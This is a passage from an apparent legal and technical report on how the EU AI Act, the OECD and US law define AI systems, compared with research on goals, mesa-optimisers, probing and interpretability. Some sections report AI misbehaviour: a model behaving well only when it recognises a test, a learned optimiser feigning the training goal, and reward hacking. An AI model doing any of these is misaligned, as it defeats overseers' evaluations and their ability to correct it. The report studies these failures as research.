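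The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse will appear to value its own position. In a detailed model of an actor-critic system like the one in the CoinRun experiment, the critic is an agent that tries to predict rewards accurately, and the actor is another agent that tries to follow the critic's advice. In a coarser model, the pair is one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models, but they show that a third, which treats only the critic as an agent, leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the game.

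### Whose adaptation counts?

A thermostat turns on a heater whenever the room falls below 20°C. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it is not an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built the thermostat to turn it on when the room is too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

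Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. If someone swapped the left and right controls of the trained CoinRun agent, it would still choose "right", because its policy no longer changes, and the character would run into the wall behind it. If the researchers retrained it with the swapped controls, it would learn to choose "left". The adaptation comes from training, and Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

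Including the creation process makes the test very broad, though. A bottle cap is no more adaptable than a rock, but its designer would have made it wider for a wider bottle, so the cap and its designer together also seem to pass.

A more serious difficulty for alignment is that the test may find the wrong goal. Moving the coin in just a few of the CoinRun training levels changed what the agent learned, so the training process was responding to where the reward was. If the test were applied to the agent together with its training, it would therefore identify the coin as the goal, as the designers intended. But the agent from the original training had learned to go right, and it ran past the coin. Testing that agent alone would not reveal this either, because the agent cannot adapt and so would be classed as having no goal.

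The test is better suited to finding out what a design encourages. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a proposal for safer recommender systems, in which developers reward a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. This was meant to remove the system's incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the developers build the model from data about past users, its predictions will reflect how recommendations changed those users' opinions. If people's opinions had responded differently, training would have produced different recommendations. By the causal test, the system is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although its developers did not intend this.

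The optional "adaptiveness after deployment" in the AI Act is quite different from the adaptation in the causal test. Recital 12 refers to a system changing its behaviour by learning during use. Under the causal test, what matters is whether the behaviour would change *because the effects of the system's actions had changed*, and the designer may make that change in behaviour before the product is sold.

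A phone keyboard that counts the words its owner types and suggests the most frequent ones is adaptive in the Act's sense, since the same letters may bring up a different suggestion next month. If a fault made every accepted suggestion insert the wrong word, the keyboard would go on counting and suggesting words as before, so on its own it fails the causal test. The thermostat and its designer together pass the test, but the thermostat does not learn in use.

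Language models are harder to classify. If a user tells one in a prompt that the controls are reversed, it may choose different moves even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. An experimenter could count this as adaptation by the model itself if they treat the prompt as information about the world, but not if they treat it as another input to a fixed policy. It is also unclear whether this change in behavior would count as "self-learning" under recital 12.

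### Search guided by an objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what someone optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but many may have no goal. The bottle cap, for example, has the purpose of keeping water in the bottle, but it does not look for ways to do so. Its designer did that by considering possible shapes and picking one that worked.

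Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, so observing its behaviour alone isn't enough to tell.

Two programs can guide a mouse through the same thousand known mazes in different ways. One looks up each move in a table that lists the right move for every square of every maze. The other has a map of the current maze and a rule that gives 1 point for reaching the cheese, and it tries out routes on the map until it finds the best one. Only the second program is an optimiser, but both make exactly the same moves in these mazes, so any measure based on those moves gives them the same score.

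The two programs differ when the maze or the objective changes. The searching program can solve maze 1,001 from the map, but the table has no entries for it. If someone edits the searching program's rule to give the point for reaching a trap, it will find the trap just as efficiently. Changing a single entry in the table would not have this effect. Internal search matters for alignment risk because a system that searches can work out new ways to achieve its objective in unfamiliar situations, even if that objective is not the intended one.

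Developers don't choose between these designs when they train a neural network. Training adjusts the network until it scores well, which might produce either one. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that searches a *mesa-optimiser*, from the Greek for "below", because it sits below the training process, itself an optimiser. Its objective is a learned goal in a strict sense, because the network uses it to choose what to do. They cite research showing that networks can learn optimisation procedures, but they wrote that it was very poorly understood when this happens in ordinary training.

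As in CoinRun, the learned objective can differ from the training objective even if the training score is perfect. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors that all happen to be red. If it had learned to search for red things, then in a building with blue doors and red furniture it would navigate expertly to the furniture. They also discuss a worse case, in which a system understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to another objective. During training, that system could behave just like one that had adopted the intended goal.

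"Explicit" has a different meaning here than in law. For the OECD and the European Commission, an explicit objective is one that a developer encodes directly. In a mesa-optimiser, training produced the objective, and perhaps nobody has read it. Such an objective could therefore be explicitly represented in the network but "implicit" under Article 3(1).

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. Research on animals gives some reason to doubt that a stored objective is necessary. In work that Rajcic and Søgaard cite, El-Gaby and colleagues found that mice learning a task represented how far they had progressed through it. Tracking progress in this way may be enough to guide a mouse to several destinations without a separate representation of where it wants to go.

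### Maps and plans in a language model

After comparing the moves of the language model GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes with the best possible moves, Arghal and colleagues looked for signs of planning inside the model. Before it answers, the model computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers recorded activations at three depths in the network and trained a *probe*, a small separate classifier, to predict from them whether each square of the grid contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. If the probe succeeds on grids it was not trained on, the activations must contain information about the layout.

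The resulting maps were rough. The best kind of probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler, linear probe labelled only 39.1% correctly on those grids, which suggests that the model stores the layout in a complicated form. The better probe usually found the goal, but it also marked several nearby squares as goals. Its best guess was, on average, less than two steps from the right square, even in the largest grids. It was much worse at finding walls.

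A wrong move might be sensible if the model has an inaccurate picture of the maze. The researchers therefore worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

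That evidence is suggestive but weaker than it first looks. With only four possible moves, and often more than one good one, some mistakes would match an inaccurate map by luck. The model's moves also fit the real maze better overall, with about 87% optimal in the real maze and 83% on the decoded map. The researchers attribute this gap to having to pick one square each for the agent and the goal on a blurry map. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did, but extra candidates also make it easier for a move to count as right.

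Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together from its activations. Using activations from after the model had written out its reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Activations from before the reasoning were more informative about longer plans. With these, the probe got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Part of that advantage may come from paths that go straight for several squares, since a probe that gets the first move right can often get the others right by repeating it.

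Reasoning apparently shifted what the model's activations encoded from the general layout towards the next step. Maps decoded from the activations were 75% accurate before the reasoning and 60% accurate after it.

A probe can show that information is present, but the model might not use it. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. If the model relied on those activations, its moves should have changed. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations at every depth of the network at once, either where the text described the grid or just before the model gave its move. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes had read the maps had no effect. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave open the causal link between the decoded maps and the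 model's behaviour.

The probes also don't explain why the model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. They had no category for keys, and the researchers trained them on mazes that had only the ordinary goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because its training data included so much text about games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. One could test this by looking for a representation of the key as something worth reaching and checking whether removing that representation stops the detours.

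The findings are consistent with planning towards a goal, but they do not show that the system is an optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define one. A decoded plan could come from a search through possible routes, or from learned rules that produce a whole route at once. The experiments did not identify a search procedure or an objective that scores the routes.

### A thousand small networks

Probes can also fail completely. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of artificial data points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. The researchers then used linear and non-linear classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither type of classifier did better than chance.

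Their explanation is *multiple realisability*, the idea that many different mechanisms can produce the same result. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. If its task is to multiply the input by 6, the weights could be 2 and 3, or −2 and −3. If the task is to multiply by −6, they could be −2 and 3, or 2 and −3. Each weight is as likely to be positive in one task as in the other, so neither weight alone shows which task the network performs, but their product does.

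The example also shows why the weights could contain information about the task even though the classifier failed. A network's weights determine how it sorts any given point, so two networks that sort points differently must have different weights. The classifier may have been unable to find this information, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that its built-in biases could explain the failure. They prefer the deeper explanation that networks do not encode goals directly.

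Their networks are also a poor test of goals in a strict sense. A network that sorts points into two groups has a training objective, but it does not act, plan or search, so it probably has no goal on the account of Hubinger and colleagues. The experiment also used raw weights, while most work on language models examines activations, the values a network computes for a particular input. The result is a good reason to distrust a universal goal detector that works from weights, but much weaker evidence against finding a goal in one well-studied model.

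Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a goal may lie partly outside the system that pursues it, a problem that better tools would not remove. Their mouse learns to look for something yellow and knows nothing about cheese. If cheese is the only yellow thing in its world, one could say that the mouse is looking for cheese, but examining its brain would reveal only "yellow". The agent that learned to look for red things instead of doors is in the same position, except that the mismatch matters once the surroundings change.

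How much this matters depends on what an inspector wants to know. To predict what the system will do in new surroundings, the inspector needs to know that it is looking for yellow things, which is an internal fact. Whether it "has the goal of finding cheese" also depends on facts about its environment. Similarly, the instructions for an AI agent in use may be in a user's prompt or in a file that the agent reads, so an inspector who examined only the model would miss them. The legal definition helps here because it includes the software around the model in the AI system.

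### Interpretability as legal evidence

Research on what happens inside trained models, known as *interpretability*, has advanced since these experiments, and companies already use it to investigate their own models. The strongest argument for giving it a legal role is that it has corrected a behavioural test that would have misled an authority relying on it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted the activation pattern linked to recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

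*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into ordinary text. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns an activation into a short description, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The trained pairs captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

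The method helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. A court could probably rely on a finding like that, because anyone can check the faulty data.

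Findings about what a model believes or wants are harder to check. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. A description that allows a good reconstruction of the activation may still be wrong in places, for example by naming a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and confirm them by other methods.

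One such method is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and text descriptions of its activations suggested that it was planning to end with "rabbit" before it began the second line. The researchers edited the description to say "mouse", converted the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, but it is better evidence than a probe's reading because it shows that the pattern affects what the model does.

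The researchers also tested the method on a model that other researchers had deliberately made misaligned, so they already knew the cause. Automated investigators with the method found the cause more often than those without it, even without seeing the training data. Tests like this could eventually give an error rate, which an expert witness would need. But a fault that researchers put into a model on purpose may be easier to find than a goal that emerged unnoticed.

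A detector can also be reliable without detecting a goal. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Such a signal could help show that a model cheated on a particular occasion, but by itself it does not show whether the model was pursuing the score or following a habit from training that happened to produce a high score.

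Researchers disagree about how much better the evidence will get. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons are understandable even in very large models, and that flaws in earlier researchers' networks and tools misled them. If the hypothesis is right, investigators could study a model's own parts directly, which would make their findings easier for others to check. They would still have to show which of those parts together amount to a goal.

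The large laboratories have become more cautious about seeking complete explanations of how models work. Nanda and colleagues describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Investigating unwanted behaviour often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly.

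For now, interpretability could probably support a narrow legal finding, such as that a model recognised a test or that a particular pattern in its activations contributed to a decision. Such a finding would also need support from behavioural tests, and preferably from an experiment that changes the pattern. A finding that a system has a certain goal is a much stronger claim because it covers situations that nobody has tried. No current method can establish that alone.

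Access is a further obstacle. To investigate an incident, an authority needs the exact version of the model, everything it had read at the time, and the ability to record and alter its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for several open models, which outsiders can examine. For a closed model, an authority would depend on the developer, whose own conduct might be under investigation.

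## Which systems each definition covers

An authority deciding whether the AI Act applies to a product mostly needs to know how the developer built it, and rarely needs to examine its activations or work out what goals the product pursues. Almost any program has an objective in the broad sense of Article 3(1) and works with some independence, so "infers" is the word in the definition that separates AI from other software. The results can be odd. For example, the European Commission's guidelines classify a spam filter as AI but not a chess program that plans several moves ahead.

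### Inference as the dividing line

Apart from the capability to infer, the Act's definition excludes little. A payroll program has an objective (paying everyone the right amount), runs at the end of each month without anyone's help, and produces outputs that change people's bank balances. It falls outside the Act only because people wrote all its rules. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and paragraph 26 of the European Commission's guidelines calls the capability to infer a "key, indispensable condition".

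"Inference" has several meanings outside the Act. Statisticians use it to mean drawing conclusions about a population from a sample, and machine-learning engineers use it to mean running a trained model on new data. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as reasoning from known premises, which can be facts or rules, to conclusions. Under that definition, even the payroll program performs inference, because it applies a tax rule to a salary.

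The Commission sees no conflict with the standard, but its reading depends on how developers build a system. In paragraph 29, the Commission explains that "infers how to generate outputs" refers to the building phase. A spam filter qualifies because its developer used labelled emails to derive the rule it applies.

Recital 12 lists two kinds of techniques that make inference possible: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The second kind includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which applied rules that doctors had supplied. Such a system differs little from the payroll program, because people wrote every rule in both.

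Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, offer a clearer test for systems that learn from data. They interpret the Act to mean that a system can infer if data at least partly shape the form of the rule that turns its inputs into outputs. Most of the disputes are about how much the data must shape that form, which the Act doesn't specify.

### What the guidelines exclude

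Paragraphs 40 to 51 describe software that the Commission places outside the definition. According to paragraph 41, some of it can infer "in a narrow manner" but has only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust its output autonomously. This reason is surprising because Article 3(1) doesn't require a system to adapt, and a spam filter doesn't adjust anything once its developer has frozen it.

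The Commission also excludes systems that aid mathematical optimisation, the search for values that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. It puts systems that speed up physical simulations in the same category. A weather service, for example, might train a model to approximate the slowest part of its simulation, such as the behaviour of clouds, so that the forecast arrives sooner. The established physical model still produces the forecast. Another example is a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and to divide power and bandwidth among its transponders. The Commission explains in paragraph 45 that such adjustments improve computational performance and don't change a decision-making model "in an intelligent way".

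Basic data processing is easier to recognise. It includes a database query for all customers who bought a certain product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a sales dashboard that shows totals and trends but doesn't recommend which products to promote.

Simple prediction systems include a program that always predicts a share's historical average price, and one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature using last week's average. The Commission accepts that such programs may technically rely on machine learning, but excludes them because a basic statistical rule could perform as well.

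Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for problems that would take too long to solve exactly. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm.

### The chess program and the spam filter

A minimax program chooses a move by assuming that its opponent will always make the most damaging reply. Suppose it can either capture a pawn or move a knight. If it captures the pawn, one reply leaves it a pawn ahead, but another takes its queen, for a net score of −8. If it moves the knight, the possible replies leave it at 0 or +0.5. The worst result is −8 for the capture and 0 for the knight move, so the program moves the knight. Real programs repeat this reasoning over many moves and score the final positions with a formula that people wrote.

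The program's objective is in its code, and it compares possible actions by their consequences. It fits Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition of an optimiser, though many trained networks may not. The spam filter gives each message a score based on its words and other features. It doesn't compare actions, and the score doesn't depend on whether anyone reads it.

In paragraph 33, the Commission nevertheless uses the spam filter as its example of supervised learning in an AI system, and in paragraph 48 it excludes the minimax program from the definition. It reasons that classical heuristics apply predefined rules, while modern machine learning adjusts its models to data. But this comparison covers only machine learning. Expert systems also apply predefined rules, and paragraph 39 lists them as AI, along with "search and optimisation methods", which include minimax. Paragraph 39 also names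 sorting among the operations that such systems use to "reason", while paragraph 46 excludes databases that sort.

The OECD takes the opposite view of chess programs from the Commission, although their definitions are nearly identical. Its memorandum names game-playing systems and planning algorithms among its examples of AI systems with explicit objectives. The post that summarises the memorandum also discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers gave it the rules, which let it play legal moves but not good ones. The good moves came largely from its "prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories in the game". The post has a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own, but the list of examples comes from the memorandum.

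Applying paragraph 48 only to programs that look a short way ahead could reconcile them, but the Commission doesn't specify how far ahead a program may look before it becomes AI, and nothing in Article 3(1) suggests such a limit. The source of the scoring formula, however, does affect whether a program counts as AI. If a developer replaced the handwritten formula with one learned from past games and left the search unchanged, the program would become an AI system.

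### Critics of the exclusions, and a defence

The exclusions drew criticism within days of their first publication in February 2025. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), finds that the guidelines contradict the Act. According to recital 12, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing". The Commission writes that some optimisation methods have the capacity to infer but do not transcend basic data processing, which is impossible if the recital is right.

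ICCL also objects to two of the Commission's reasons for excluding systems. Paragraph 42 suggests that long use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing, but the age of a technique has no bearing on whether it infers. Spam filters, for example, have also been around for decades. Paragraph 49 excludes a system if a basic statistical rule could match its performance. Taken literally, this would exempt a large neural network that performs no better than an average. A developer could sell a useless tool for predicting which prisoners will reoffend and argue that its poor performance puts it outside the definition, even though the people it misjudges would need the law's protection more than most.

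The law firm Linklaters points out in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* (2025) that many AI tools are themselves just solving optimisation problems. Training a neural network, for example, means searching for the weights that minimise its errors. Linklaters suspects that the exclusion for weather models is based on a subjective view of their purpose rather than on the technology. It also finds "logic-based" unhelpful for identifying AI, because all computer programs use logic.

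The dispute with the largest practical consequences is over regression, a family of standard statistical methods. Linear regression fits a straight line to data, and logistic regression turns a weighted sum of facts about a case into a probability. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve, accelerate or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *What is an AI system?*, takes this to exclude linear regression itself. ICCL thinks the paragraph excludes regression only when used to aid optimisation. If an agency uses logistic regression to decide who is eligible for benefits, the system is AI on ICCL's reading, because the method shapes the decision.

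Poretschkin and Naeven explain why the paragraph is so hard to interpret. Fitting a regression is a form of optimisation, but so is training any other machine-learning model, and regression generally doesn't involve speeding up or approximating an optimisation method. The drafting history doesn't settle the question. The annex of techniques in the Commission's 2021 draft included general statistical procedures and optimisation methods as well as machine learning, and critics objected that it would cover a lot of conventional software. A compromise draft from the Council of the EU replaced the annex with recitals that named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique, but the final Act names no such methods.

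The best defence of the exclusions is that they rarely matter in practice. Linklaters criticises the guidelines but describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep", because its main obligations concern a few narrow categories of use. It says the technology needed for those uses will often clearly be AI, and that for other uses, whether a system counts as AI is "largely academic". The European Commission likewise expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no regulatory requirements under the Act, not counting the duty to support AI literacy.

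There is also a good reason for a definition to separate learned rules from handwritten ones: people can check handwritten rules more easily, even if this difference has little to do with goals. A programmer can find the line in a payroll program that produced a wrong payment, but a spam filter's developer may be unable to say why it blocked a particular message, because training produced its rule.

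Courts may still have to decide which systems the definition covers. A court in Sofia has asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether a program that helps an expert witness write a report is a high-risk AI system. The software simulates a road accident from data that the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). If it only applies the laws of mechanics, it should fall outside the definition. But the Bulgarian court's question, as EU Law Radar reproduces it, covers software that "generates automated outcomes *or* uses elements of artificial intelligence" (emphasis added), which implies that automation alone might be enough. The judges may never reach this point, since another of the ten questions is whether the Act can apply to proceedings that began before the Act itself applied.

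### Two scorecards, one of them possibly not AI

Credit scoring is the weak spot in the argument that the exclusions hardly matter. The Act lists it as a high-risk use, but lenders often do it with logistic regression. To find out whether such systems infer, Poretschkin and Naeven rank techniques by how much the data determine:

- **Level 0:** nothing. People write the whole rule.
- **Level 1:** the numbers in a formula whose form people have fixed, as in ordinary regression.
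- **Level 2:** a choice among options that people have listed, such as which facts about a borrower to include.
- **Level 3:** the structure of the rule, as in a decision tree, which works out its own sequence of questions.
- **Level 4:** the features that the rule uses, as in deep neural networks and language models.

Level 0 is clearly outside the Act, and levels 3 and 4 are clearly inside. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, level 1 is probably outside and level 2 is uncertain. But one could argue that a formula is "derived" from data once data determine its numbers, which would put level 1 inside the Act.

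The researchers then built two scorecards from a public data set of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard gives points for facts such as income and late payments, and every 20 additional points double the odds of repayment. On one card, a borrower with no recent payments between 30 and 59 days late gets 8 points, and a borrower with one gets −13. This 21-point difference cuts the odds by slightly more than half, for example from 14 to 1 to just under 7 to 1.

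For the semi-automated card, a decision tree divided each fact into ranges, and another procedure added facts one at a time as long as each one improved the predictions enough. For the manual card, the researchers studied tables of default rates, chose the ranges themselves, and kept the facts that passed a fixed threshold. Logistic regression calculated the final weights for both cards. The tree puts the semi-automated card at level 3, and the manual card is at level 1.

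The semi-automated card is an AI system subject to high-risk duties and the manual card may not be, although borrowers would hardly notice the difference between them. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the semi-automated card rates the defaulter as the greater risk 85.2% of the time, and the manual card does so 85.0% of the time. For the late payments described above, the two cards use the same ranges, and their points differ by at most one.

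People can also move a system from one side of the definition to the other by editing it. The tree split monthly income into so many ranges that two neighbouring ones earned the same points. An expert who merged them would leave the card at level 3. But Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that the system would lose its capability to infer if experts replaced all of the tree's ranges with their own. A lender could therefore run the tree, round its ranges by hand and claim that people had designed the card. An authority would need good records of the development process to disprove the claim.

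ICCL has the better argument on the narrower question of paragraph 42. The paragraph is about speeding up calculations, whereas lenders use credit scorecards to decide how to treat people. It would also be strange for the Act to list credit scoring as high-risk while excluding one of the most common ways of doing it. The guidelines are not binding, so an authority could adopt ICCL's reading without waiting for the Commission to amend them.

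### Ten systems compared

American officials have taken almost the opposite approach to simple systems. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies how to interpret section 238(g) for a memorandum on their use of AI. According to OMB, no system is "too simple" to qualify, whatever its type of model or number of parameters. A system can qualify without any autonomy, and with or without human oversight. But OMB excludes systems whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules", so here too the main division is between learned and handwritten rules.

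In the table, a verdict is in bold if an official text names the system or its kind. The other verdicts are this report's own application of the definitions. The last two columns cover whether each system pursues a goal, judged by its behaviour in one and by its causes and internal structure in the other. None of the verdicts in those two columns are official.

| System | EU AI Act | OECD | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Section 238(g) | Goal, judged by behaviour | Goal, judged by causes or structure |
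|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | out | unclear | unclear | unclear | borderline | only together with its designer |
| Forecast from last week's average | **out** | unclear | probably in | unclear | no | no |
| Minimax chess program | **out** | **in** | probably in | unclear | yes | yes |
| Logistic-regression credit scorer | disputed | in | in | in | no | no |
| Spam filter | **in** | **in** | in | **in** | no | no |
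| Self-taught chess program | **in** | **in** | in | **in** | yes | yes, if it searches |
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning | **in** | **in** | in | **in** | probably | together with its training |
| Chat model without tools | **in** | **in** | in | **in** | weakly | unclear |
| The same model as an AI agent | in | in | in | **in** | yes, to varying degrees | unclear |
| Team of AI agents | in | in | in | in | depends on the boundary | depends on the boundary |

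Whether a thermostat counts as AI is unclear under three of the definitions, for different reasons. The OECD accepts objectives that are only implicit in rules, as a thermostat's may be, but it also requires inference and sees "no clear red line" between AI and other software. A thermostat fits the first sentence of the definition in the U.S. Code (2024), because it makes decisions that influence a real environment for an objective that a person set. The second sentence adds that AI systems automatically turn what they perceive into models, which a thermostat doesn't do. A court would have to decide whether that sentence is a requirement or only a description.

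Read literally, the first part of section 238(g) covers the device, which operates in unpredictable weather without human supervision. OMB's reading excludes it because a person wrote its rule.

For the average-based forecast, it is unclear whether a single number can be a model. The number comes from data, which favours including the forecast under the American federal code and perhaps the OECD definition. OMB's refusal to exclude simple systems also favours including it. But a person wrote the rule "take the average of the last seven days", and because the program uses only seven days of data, it never improves as data accumulate.

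The minimax chess program is hard to classify under section 238(g). The fifth limb lists a software agent that achieves goals by planning as an example of AI, and a chess program plans. But OMB's guidance would exclude the program because it follows only rules that people wrote. The statute should take priority over guidance written for one memorandum, though a judge might doubt that Congress was thinking of chess programs.

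The credit scorer has no bold type because officials don't name logistic regression in the relevant passages, and whether it counts as machine learning is part of the dispute. The OECD lists "simple classifiers" among systems with explicit objectives, and a program that sorts applicants into good and bad risks is a simple classifier. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the definitions outside Europe cover it.

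The self-taught chess program learns by playing against itself. If it also searches through future moves, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does, its internal structure resembles that of the minimax program. If it chooses moves without such a search, someone would have to look inside the network to find out whether it plans. The recommender's behaviour is probably easier to predict if we assume it seeks clicks, but on the causal account most of its goal-directedness comes from training, which responds to the clicks.

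An observer has little behaviour to judge when a chat model answers once and stops. The same model has more chances to pursue and reveal a goal when software lets it use tools over many steps. This change is not significant under any of the legal definitions. The agent's bold verdict comes from the software agent example in section 238(g), which Congress wrote years before anyone built an agent from a chat model.

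All four legal definitions cover the last six systems, from the spam filter to the team of agents. They disagree only about simpler systems, where less is usually at stake. Because the definitions cover both a spam filter and a team of agents, they can't identify the systems that pursue goals most strongly. Later tests in the law would have to do that.

Judged by the technical accounts, the EU definition is both too broad and too narrow, because it includes the spam filter, which pursues no goal, and excludes the minimax chess program, which does. Excluding the satellite system may be more serious than excluding the chess program, because the satellite system keeps redistributing power and bandwidth as demand changes. The definition could also exclude a warehouse planner that uses handwritten rules to search for the best routes, even though its mistakes might injure someone.

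If the standard is instead the harm that the Act aims to prevent, including a credit scorer makes sense, because it can lead a bank to refuse someone a loan for a bad reason even though it has no goal. The gap is then at level 0, because the Act would not apply to a scorecard that a bank wrote entirely by hand, with points based on its staff's experience, however unfair the card was. The applicant would have to rely on consumer, banking or anti-discrimination law.

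### Where one system ends and another begins

Each row of the table assumes that everyone agrees on what the system is. This matters under the AI Act because each system's risk category determines the obligations of the people responsible for it, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains.

In the scorecard example, whether there is an AI system at all can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. The decision tree that divides incomes into ranges produces no prediction or decision about a borrower, so on its own it isn't an AI system. The logistic regression on its own is at level 1 and may not be one either. An authority finds a system that infers at level 3 only if it looks at the whole workflow. Poretschkin and Naeven assume that the component with the highest level sets the level for the whole, which seems sensible but is not a rule in the Act.

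Sun and colleagues propose a simple distinction between models and systems for neural networks. The *model* consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's parts. The *system* is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A language model that runs in two products is then one model in two systems, each with its own intended purpose. The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, but the Commission's guidelines do not address the difference between models and systems.

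The boundary between a model and the system built on it has already mattered in legal cases. Chinese authorities prosecuted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, for producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that components they had added drew out the obscene replies. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures, which changed the system, but the model may still have contained the data.

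A company can also use the boundary as a defence. Clearview AI built a facial recognition system with up to three billion images. When regulators objected, the company argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database derived from the images. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is better evidence that companies will make this argument than that the argument works.

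Part of the confusion comes from a change in what "model" means. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, an agent's model is its knowledge of how the world works. The model predicts the results of different actions, and another part of the agent chooses which action to take. In 2022 the OECD still described AI models as representations of a system's environment, but by 2024 it called a model a core component that a system uses to make inferences. Today's language models often choose the action themselves. The software around an agent supplies the tools and instructions, but how the agent uses them depends largely on a model that another company may have trained.

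The US Office of Management and Budget defines "AI system" separately from "AI", using the definition in the Advancing American AI Act. That definition covers software that operates "in whole or in part" using AI, but excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors or map navigation systems. The same language model could therefore be part of an AI system when an agency builds it into its own case-handling software, but not when it is a feature of the agency's word processor.

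Teams of agents make a system's boundary harder to find because there may be no single product. If one company sells a group of agents that plan trips together, it is natural to treat the group as one system, since Article 3(1) does not limit how many models or programs a "machine-based system" may contain. But a hotel-finding agent from another company has its own provider and intended purpose, and may work with the others for only a few seconds. Although each agent is an AI system under the Act, the combination may have no provider of its own.

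Where the boundary of a system is drawn makes little difference to whether the Act applies, but it affects who is responsible for what several agents do together. Suppose two shops each use an agent to set prices, and each agent learns that the other matches its increases. Prices rise, although neither shop asked for that and neither agent could have caused it alone. Testing either agent in isolation might reveal nothing wrong. The technical accounts don't supply a natural boundary either. The causal test by Kenton and colleagues can merge two agents with the same utility function into one, and a behavioural measure gives different results depending on whose actions the observer counts. The European Commission advises looking at the "specific architecture and functionality of a given system", which requires first deciding whether the system is one agent or both.

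## Whether goals and autonomy track alignment risk

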